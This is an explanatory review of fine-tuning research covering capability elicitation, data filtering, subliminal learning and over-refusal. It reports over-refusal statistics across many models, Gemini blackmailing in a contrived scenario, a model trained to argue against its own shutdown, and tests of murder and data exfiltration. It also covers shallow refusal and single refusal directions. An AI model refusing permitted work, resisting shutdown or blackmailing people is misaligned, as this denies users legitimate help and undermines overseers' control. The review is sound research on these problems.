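Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of added weights, and its length is counted in bits. The hypothesis is then that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so the study reports the shortest programs found.

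On a test of school mathematics, the pretrained models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. These gains depended on pretraining. With randomly set weights, the best score the researchers could get from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

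But SmolLM3 stopped improving on the same test only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, because a little information often produces a large first improvement, but reaching the highest possible score may take a great deal more.

The study also measured fully post-trained models (post-training is all the training after pretraining). These needed only about a kilobyte to come close to their best scores, whereas the pretrained Olmo 3 7B had needed about 600 kilobytes. This supports the view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, the post-training data for both models included training examples for the tests, so the models may have learned some of the necessary skill then.

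### Style, skills and opinions

Fine-tuning may bring out some behaviours and teach others. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates behaviour that a pretrained model already produces reliably, which training only has to stabilise, from behaviour that training must create. It puts many kinds of formatting, style and instruction following in the first group. This agrees with earlier comparisons of token probabilities, which found that supervised fine-tuning mostly changes stylistic tokens (summarised in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

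Parts of more complex skills can also be present before fine-tuning. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gave models real software bugs to fix. A pretrained Qwen model often edited the code and ran tests, but had trouble recovering from mistakes and finishing the job. Its post-trained version did both more reliably. A pretrained MiMo model more often kept exploring the files without making useful edits. The pretrained and post-trained models used different software to do the work, so the comparison between them is rough.

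Transfer between skills is harder to interpret. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) trained a large Qwen model on 363 long office tasks, and the model improved at software engineering, which the tasks didn't include. The training may have taught the model general habits, such as checking its work, or it may have brought out habits the model already had.

Looking inside the network also leaves the question open, because how much fine-tuning appears to change a model can depend on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model with a billion weights on four separate tasks. The hidden vectors barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 to the originals (1 means the same direction). But when Chopra broke the vectors down into features with a sparse autoencoder, the similarity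 fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how a pretrained model first becomes an assistant.

Changes in a model's opinions are evidence against the narrow version of the hypothesis, in which fine-tuning selects only a format. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two public sets of demonstrations and asked them 550 questions about contested subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on the other set, Alpaca, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

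The demonstrations thus determined which opinion the model expressed. It could still have been reproducing one of several views from its pretraining data, so the result is compatible with a broader hypothesis that covers opinions as well as style. Later preference training with DPO on a popular dataset had a smaller effect, moving stances on three subjects by at most 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to pairs in which both answers expressed similar values. When they built pairs with clearly opposed values, preference training did change the model's stances.

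### Removing the examples of a behaviour

Deleting examples is a clearer test than adding them. A model that learned a habit from particular demonstrations shouldn't acquire it when trained without them, but if fine-tuning only brings the habit out, other demonstrations may bring it out just as well.

In 2026, Rosser and Lee ran this test on the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, starting from the version that had finished pretraining but had not yet gone through SFT. To save computation, they trained it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a hundredth of the demonstrations for the Think model. They then chose seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more than the original:

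- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of China's government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee ranked all the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it. One ranking came from a language model that read every example. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's hidden vectors. Others came from comparing changes in those vectors or from using gradients to estimate each example's influence. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of the examples, trained the model again, and compared it with a model trained with the same number of examples removed at random.

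For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random. The clearest case is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. In one apparent success, the model mentioned ethical frameworks less often, but that training run had produced a poor assistant that resembled the original model on every other behaviour too.

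Refusal was the exception, as removing the examples ranked highest for refusal made the model refuse less. The probe and the language-model judge were the best at finding those examples.

### A check with known bad examples

The rankings could have failed because the methods were poor. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the full mixture caused emergent misalignment, but training on the ordinary conversations alone didn't. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

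| Method of choosing examples | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in hidden vectors | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0.0% |

Filtering the data with the probe almost eliminated misalignment, even though nearly a quarter of the remaining data was still bad advice. The gradient method found more bad examples than the method based on hidden vectors but left twice as much misalignment, so the number removed wasn't all that mattered.

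This shows that the methods can find harmful data in at least some cases. But the check was much easier than the main experiment, because half the examples were bad, and the bad ones all came from one source and differed obviously from the rest. A method that can detect reckless financial advice may still miss a slight political lean in thousands of otherwise ordinary answers.

### Coding problems that bring out an assistant

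Rosser and Lee also trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Each still brought out most of the seven behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold text and validating feelings were less common than after training on the full mixture, and refusals didn't increase. Refusals did appear when the researchers added to the coding set the quarter of examples ranked highest for refusal, which is direct evidence that these examples cause refusals.

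Another test suggests why the other behaviours were so hard to remove. Before fine-tuning, the Olmo model often wandered off the subject, and only 14.5% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers. Rosser and Lee made its responses more assistant-like in two separate ways, by starting its reasoning with "Okay" and by counting only the usable answers. Both adjustments brought the results closer to the fine-tuned model's on all the behaviours, except that the "Okay" opening didn't increase refusals. For some behaviours they closed the whole gap, but a clear gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusals.

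Much of the behaviour that looked newly learned was therefore already present in the model's occasional assistant-like answers. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to refuse, which would explain why removing examples worked. But Rosser and Lee think fine-tuning also taught it to validate feelings, and filtering didn't remove that habit, so filtering doesn't always remove behaviour that fine-tuning taught.

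Some of the behaviour already present in the Olmo model may have come from its intermediate training rather than from ordinary web text. That training data included Tulu 3, an earlier instruction set whose material the developers reused for SFT. If an example is deleted from the fine-tuning set, the model may therefore still have seen similar ones earlier. Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on a version from before the intermediate stage, which needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. With this version, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and training on one kind of example brought out less of the assistant's usual behaviour.

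The fine-tuned model also gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 Think model. The results might differ for full fine-tuning on all 2.3 million examples, but they are strong evidence against the assumption that each habit comes from the examples that display it.

### Where Gemini's traits come from

In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (June 2026), Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in much larger models. It gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other training. The tests measured unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, cheating on programming tasks and choices in ethical dilemmas, and included 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The two kinds of model scored very similarly on nearly everything.

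Most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits thus seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, though the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. One commenter suggested another explanation for the similar scores, that Gemini's reinforcement learning may have done little for safety. Google DeepMind warns against assuming the result will hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

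If SFT is responsible, filtering its data should be a good way to remove unwanted traits. But a follow-up post by Google DeepMind, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that filtering often works badly. It studied three traits of Gemini:

- expressing distress when a user repeatedly says that its answer is wrong
- doubting that the year is really 2026 when it summarises recent documents
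- blackmailing someone in a contrived fictional scenario

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set and varied the source of the answers. One version kept the original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each version.

The date confusion and the blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with those from the Olmo set, so the answers must have been largely responsible for both. Distress fell when the new prompts replaced Gemini's usual ones, and it hardly depended on which model had written the answers. The three traits don't seem to share a single cause.

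### Replacing answers and dropping prompts

Google DeepMind next looked for the prompts that mattered. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's answer or the answer in the Olmo set mentioned a date. The researchers treated these prompts differently from the rest and trained the model again.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
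| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo set | Gemini | No |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini | Yes |
| Gemini | Olmo set | Yes |
| Prompts dropped | Olmo set | No |

Replacing Gemini's answers to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail and a set of 540 role-play prompts. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with fictional roles, and that its role-play answers pass on this tendency.

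The token arithmetic may explain the difference. Deleting an answer that doubts the date removes one push towards doubt, but the other Gemini answers can still make doubt more likely through shared weights, and no example makes it less likely. Training on an answer that accepts the date lowers the probability of the alternatives to its tokens, including any that would express doubt. Google DeepMind describes the result of deletion more loosely, as nearby behaviour leaking in to fill the gap.

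Blackmail was also easier to bring out than date confusion. The researchers started with the Olmo answers and inserted Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset. For each of these prompts, one of the two models' answers was a refusal. Blackmail increased, even though the inserted answers made up less than 1% of the data and a developer looking for examples of blackmail would be unlikely to start with refusals.

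Replacing answers requires another model that lacks the trait, which is a practical drawback for developers. But once one model has a desirable behaviour, perhaps through reinforcement learning, developers can use its answers to help pass the behaviour on to later models.

### Personas or mild traces

One explanation for these failures is that the model already has an assistant persona with many traits, and almost any assistant-like data brings it out. In the Olmo experiments, the liberal lean probably came with the persona, since coding problems contain few political opinions. The same explanation also accounts for why coding data had less effect before the intermediate stage, when the persona was less developed.

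Gemini's traits are harder to explain this way. If all three came from one "Gemini" persona, they should have responded to the same changes in the data, and they didn't. A mixture of several personas could still explain them.

Training a character into a model before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that it will show up afterwards, either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, trained copies of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems. In one version of the documents the AIs behaved well, and in another they behaved badly. Both copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. They still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the differences mostly disappeared or had no consistent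 direction, and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better on one test of concern for human well-being. The documents mostly described AIs from the outside, in forms such as news articles and plot summaries. Such descriptions may shape a model's own behaviour less than the worked answers in Olmo's intermediate training.

A second explanation is that the fine-tuning data do teach the trait, but through traces too mild for a filter to detect. Perhaps many answers hedge slightly, and together they teach a habit of presenting both sides. Removing the most obvious cases would then leave most of the effect. When Rosser and Lee removed more and more of the examples ranked highest for this habit, it declined no faster than when they removed examples at random, as one would expect if the traces were spread evenly. In the Gemini experiment, date confusion also rose smoothly as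 the researchers randomly replaced more Olmo answers with Gemini's.

Neither result rules out the persona explanation, since more data could also strengthen a persona gradually. The two explanations can also work together, with mild traces of a trait bringing out a persona that has it. If the traces are readable, a careful enough judge could find them, but if any assistant-like answer brings out the persona, filtering won't help and the developer will need different answers.

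### Subliminal learning

A third possibility is that the answers transmit traits through patterns that have no readable connection to those traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's unrelated output. For example, a teacher that prefers owls can pass on that preference through lists of numbers alone. *Imprinting* (2026) examines a version closer to practice, in which teachers with different attitudes to harm write correct answers to science and mathematics questions. The data contain no harmful requests or refusals, so a filter for either would find nothing to remove.

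The original explanation of subliminal learning is that when the teacher and student start with the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output tends to move its weights towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two must start with the same weights because the same pattern in the numbers would otherwise correspond to different traits in each model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't pass between Olmo and Qwen models in either direction.

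Google DeepMind used this to argue against subliminal learning in its own experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, yet the traits passed from one to the other. The student also showed less date confusion and more blackmail than its teachers, so it wasn't simply copying their level of each trait.

The argument about starting weights has since weakened. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control did and, for those students, the typical gain in the animal's probability.

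| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and Olmo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Subliminal learning can therefore occur without shared starting weights, though it is usually much weaker. These results come mostly from models with 160 million weights and concern simple preferences, so they don't show that the effect could make Gemini blackmail someone.

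The date experiment provides better evidence. A hidden signal spread through all of Gemini's writing should depend little on the subject of the prompt, but Gemini's answers to the 734 date prompts alone were enough to cause date confusion, which points to their content. The trait also survived when the researchers dropped those prompts, so the other 9,266 answers must also have contained something that caused it. Subliminal learning could explain a small part of this, but mild traces or a persona are more likely.

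Hidden signals would still be hard to filter out where they occur. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in Olmo models. No single number in such a list reveals the preference, so a judge that reads one example at a time would find nothing to flag.

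## Refusals: steering toward declining without declining too much

Refusal was the only habit that Rosser and Lee could weaken by removing the examples of it, so those examples do have an effect. A model needs few of them to learn to refuse, but teaching it when not to refuse is much harder, because developers want more refusals on some prompts and fewer on others that look almost the same.

### A few hundred safety examples

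In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how refusals grow with the number of safety examples. They fine-tuned two early LLaMA models and a Falcon model on 20,000 general demonstrations from the Alpaca set. With this training alone, LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. They then added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations. For these, GPT-3.5 turned questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers into instructions and wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals.

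Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the training set. With 500 to 1,000 examples (2% to 5%), it was substantially lower. The models' general ability barely declined. On a test of yes-or-no reading questions, the smaller LLaMA scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

After training on 2,000 safety examples, 9% of the training set, the model gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal. Some of these prompts use a violent word in a harmless sense, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", and others have a harmless target, such as weeds in a garden. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Without such prompts, nothing in the examples contradicts a rule such as "refuse anything that mentions killing".

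In another respect, the models learned too narrow a rule. When the safety examples were questions, such as how to break into a house, the models complied with harmful instructions more often than when the examples were instructions. After training on the same set of refusals, a model can therefore refuse gardening questions and still comply with harmful requests in a different grammatical form.

### Why harmless look-alikes move too

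*Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes a repeat of this experiment on two Qwen models and a Llama model, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples. The two larger models then responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose above 20%.

The researchers also followed three prompts through the training of the smallest model. One asked what happens when a hurricane forms, one asked how to eliminate jobs at a company, and one asked about "terminating people I don't like". (They counted the last as harmful, though it could also be a question about dismissals.) For each prompt, they added up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusals, $S$:

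$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x)$$

This total can rise well before the model refuses. The totals for the two prompts about jobs and people rose and fell together, and even for the hurricane prompt the total reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

Ren and Sutherland's formula offers an explanation, since a push carries over between prompts in proportion to their similarity $K$. The researchers estimated this similarity for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary ones, and divided it by a prompt's similarity to itself:

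$$\frac{\lVert K(x', x) \rVert_F}{\lVert K(x', x') \rVert_F}$$

The bars denote the overall size of the matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A ratio near 1 means that training on the harmful prompt $x$ can move the first token of the answer to $x'$ about as strongly as training on $x'$ itself. The ratio for harmful prompts and look-alikes started high and stayed fairly stable throughout training. Safety training therefore taught the models to refuse without making the two kinds of prompt less similar internally.

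Refusals of malicious and legitimate requests still move together in some much larger models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

### Separating the prompts before safety training

If similarity causes the spillover, reducing that similarity before safety training should help. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a short stage for this, called contrastive refinement. The stage adjusts the hidden vectors that the model computes at a middle layer for 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest.

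Training compares the prompts in pairs by the cosine similarity of their vectors. It raises the similarity of two prompts of the same kind until it reaches 0.75, and lowers the similarity of a harmful prompt and a harmless one until it reaches 0.25. Pairs further from their target get more weight. A mixed pair with a similarity of 0.85 is 0.60 above its target, so it gets three times the weight of a mixed pair at 0.45, which is 0.20 above. The layers after the chosen one stay frozen. This stage took less than a minute of GPU time, compared with about 20 minutes for the safety training that followed.

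The table compares three kinds of training. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, a collection of 1,319 look-alikes that the contrastive stage didn't use.

| Model | Training | Harmless prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety examples | 72% | 72% |
| | Safety examples and look-alikes | 69% | 77% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 83% | 81% |
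| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety examples | 34% | 95% |
| | Safety examples and look-alikes | 53% | 95% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety examples | 59% | 93% |
| | Safety examples and look-alikes | 59% | 91% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 85% | 91% |

The contrastive stage greatly reduced over-refusal in all three models with little or no loss of safety. The obvious remedy, adding the same 250 look-alikes to the ordinary training set, clearly helped only the larger Qwen, though a bigger set might have helped more. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes also fell substantially after the contrastive stage, as the explanation predicts.

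The method has side effects. Llama's score on a set of hard school science questions fell from 56% to 51%, although the larger Qwen's rose from 51% to 59%. A judge model preferred these two models' answers to those of the standard versions in only 46% of comparisons. Training the smallest model for five passes instead of three lowered its win rate from 52% to 44%. The researchers haven't tested the method on models with more than 8 billion weights.

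### The first few words of a refusal

The similarity measurements used only the first token of each answer, because whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

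Opening words such as "I cannot fulfill" largely determine whether a model refuses. The pretrained version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its answers with those words cut the rate to 5.4%. The model had already learned from ordinary text that such words are seldom followed by the requested help. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

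To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the chat models with their pretrained versions token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ in the chat model and $q_k$ is its probability in the pretrained model. In the four-token example, where two steps of training raised "I" from 0.20 to 0.69, the divergence is 0.59. If a later token rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and its single alternative falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the divergence is 0.02. The researchers measured the divergence at each token of harmful answers and found it much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

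They trace this to the training examples. People who write demonstrations rarely start to comply with a request and then refuse, so SFT has almost no examples of this to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful answer for training to penalize.

Over-refusal appears easily partly because a small shift in probability from "Sure" to "I" (as in "I can't") as the first word can turn a whole answer into a refusal. Older models that didn't reason first produced that word before they had written anything about what the user wanted. Models that reason first have more opportunity to identify that "Python" in a request means the programming language.

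Researchers have since tried to make safety training affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the preference pairs made DPO suppress unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models.

### A direction for refusal

Refusal also has a fairly simple representation inside the network. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found one direction in each chat model's hidden vectors that largely controlled whether it refused. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless instructions, and their refusals of harmful ones also depended on it.

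A related study from the same year, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, used artificial requests that paired a task, such as "design", with an object, such as a cycle or a bomb. Three kinds of safety training, including SFT and DPO, changed the weights only slightly, but the changes separated requests into clusters according to whether the model treated them as safe. A harmless request that landed in the unsafe cluster would then be refused.

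*Minionese* (2026) summarises two later studies that complicate this account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that many directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, a model could refuse a request that it doesn't represent as harmful. Training might then reduce over-refusal by tying refusal more closely to harmfulness, without teaching the model anything new about which requests are harmful.

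*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more of what the model should refuse and refusing more harmless requests. The paper attributes this to a core of features that the different kinds share, alongside other features that mainly affect the style of the refusal. Training on one kind of refusal may therefore also strengthen the others.

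### From refusing to safe completions

Even a model that perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones would have trouble with requests that could be either. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for this reason. Earlier models had learned to comply fully or refuse outright, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. The researchers asked one of these models, o3, for the same details about igniting a fireworks material in two wordings. It fully answered the version that read like a technical calculation and refused the one that began "Tell me how to".

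OpenAI's newer method judges the answer instead of the prompt. During SFT, demonstrations show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model then scores how helpful an answer is ($h$) and another how safe it is ($s$), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

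$$r = h \cdot s$$

The table applies this to four answers to a risky technical question, with invented scores. The last column gives the reward if only a refusal counts as correct.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Refusal label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Instructions without the most dangerous details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
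| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 |

If training subtracts the group average, here 0.275, from each answer's score, it would push the general explanation up and the bare refusal down. It would also push the second answer up slightly, even though that answer is only half safe. Multiplying the scores keeps clearly dangerous answers from being rewarded, but a borderline answer can still score higher than a refusal if it is helpful enough.

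Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with the method was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones, apart from a small decline in safety on malicious requests about illegal activities. The researchers think these additional failures were probably less severe. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, average helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

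On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives scores up to 3, so part of the gain follows from what the training rewarded. The human ratings are more convincing. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activities, reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, and 87% of the old version's.

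OpenAI used this training for GPT-5. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so safety training may account for only part of this improvement. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the new method left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

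*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step refusal scale that lets training distinguish cautious answers from useless ones. The scale runs from a direct answer to a shutdown, in which the model scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests.

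### Over-refusal in the models of 2026

Current models rarely fail the older tests. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models in August 2026 on thousands of prompts from public collections. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused, counting an answer as a refusal only if two judge models agreed. The prompts in the first three collections are meant to be harmless, and those in HarmBench are harmful.

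| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest dates from 2023, and researchers now use its prompts in training, so a low score may not predict how a model handles new wordings. On the harder collections, models that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. But Gemini 3 Flash refused more of HarmBench's harmful prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did and fewer of FalseReject's harmless ones, so the trade-off isn't the same for every model.

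The figures for Opus 5 leave out requests that a separate classifier blocked before or while the model was answering. The classifier stopped a further 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, 13.0% of FalseReject and 34.6% of HarmBench. If these blocks are counted, Opus 5 is among the stricter systems. Nearly three quarters of its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard came from the classifier, and fine-tuning the model's answers wouldn't change those. Some tests, such as *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, count filtered responses as refusals by the model.

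The measured refusal rate also depends on how researchers detect refusals. A search for typical refusal phrases would have put GPT-5 mini's overall rate at 32.8%, while Jordan's judges put it at 20.9%. The model often opens with such a phrase and then answers anyway, so its first few words indicate a refusal less reliably than Llama 2's did.

Developers' own tests can show much lower refusal rates than other tests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign test requests sent through the programming interface and 0.34% of those sent on the Claude website. For the earlier Fable 5, the figures were 0.01% and 0.59%. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam test, while three other models refused at most 0.4%. On the questions it answered, Fable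 5 was right 96.6% of the time, at least as often as any of the others.

Cybersecurity filters cause similar problems. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate text-based environments, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items and Fable 5 refused 80%. Nearly all of these refusals came with a notice about prohibited cyber content.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect how often a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes tests in which models chose between a certain result and a gamble. In one task about the model's own autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option came first. A safety filter was involved here too, but its output included no reasons, so the researchers couldn't establish the cause. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused.

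These tests concentrate on difficult or unusual requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for everyday use, based on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

Few developers publish refusal rates for each stage of training, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports them for two open models. After SFT, the model with 8 billion weights refused 3.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, and the one with 70 billion refused 2.9%. By the end of training, the rates had risen to 81.5% and 67.6%. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, but the test stayed the same, so they can't explain the increase. Reinforcement learning had raised the larger model's rate to 24.7%, but most of the rise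 in both models came from DPO. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, by contrast, DPO made models refuse less when most of the training pairs contained two refusals.

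## What fine-tuning damages and how long its effects last

Over-refusal is related to what developers were trying to teach, but fine-tuning can also cause unrelated damage. It can make the model worse at solving hard problems and make its answers less truthful and less varied. The next round of training may also remove the intended behaviour.

### Answers written by another model

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers from a stronger one. To test how this affects the model's ability, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on two traits, self-preservation (arguing against its own shutdown) and concern for animals. GPT-4.1 drafted every answer, then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B itself rewrote the answers to make the reasons behind the trait more explicit.

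Before training, the model correctly answered about 73% of GPQA, a test of very hard science questions. Training on its own rewrites lowered this to 67% for the animal trait and 69% for self-preservation. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered it to 57–60%, but GPT-4.1's rewrites also taught both traits more strongly than the model's own did.

Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did no more damage to Qwen3.5-4B than its own rewrites. The harm therefore seems to depend on how unfamiliar the text is to the model, and the rewrites to which Qwen3.5-4B assigned the lowest probability did harm it most. This fits the token arithmetic, in which unlikely tokens get the strongest push. But the evidence comes mainly from GPQA. A general knowledge test showed no clear difference between the two kinds of rewrite, and mathematics scores fell about equally with both.

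De la Fuente and Conmy found a larger loss in Qwen3-32B, whose GPQA score fell from 70% to 48% after they trained it on 9,963 answers in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to make the model less inclined to protect itself. In fictional scenarios that tested for murder and exfiltration (smuggling out data), its average rate of misbehaviour fell from over 40% to about 2%.

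Much of that drop came from answers that the model never finished. In a related run, the trained model gave a final answer to 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before training, and a longer limit on its answers would have made little difference. It also did worse on the questions it finished. Excluding the 5% of tokens that the original model gave the lowest probability from the training loss brought the GPQA score back up to 63%, which supports the explanation based on unlikely tokens. The gain was smaller with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

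### Replay

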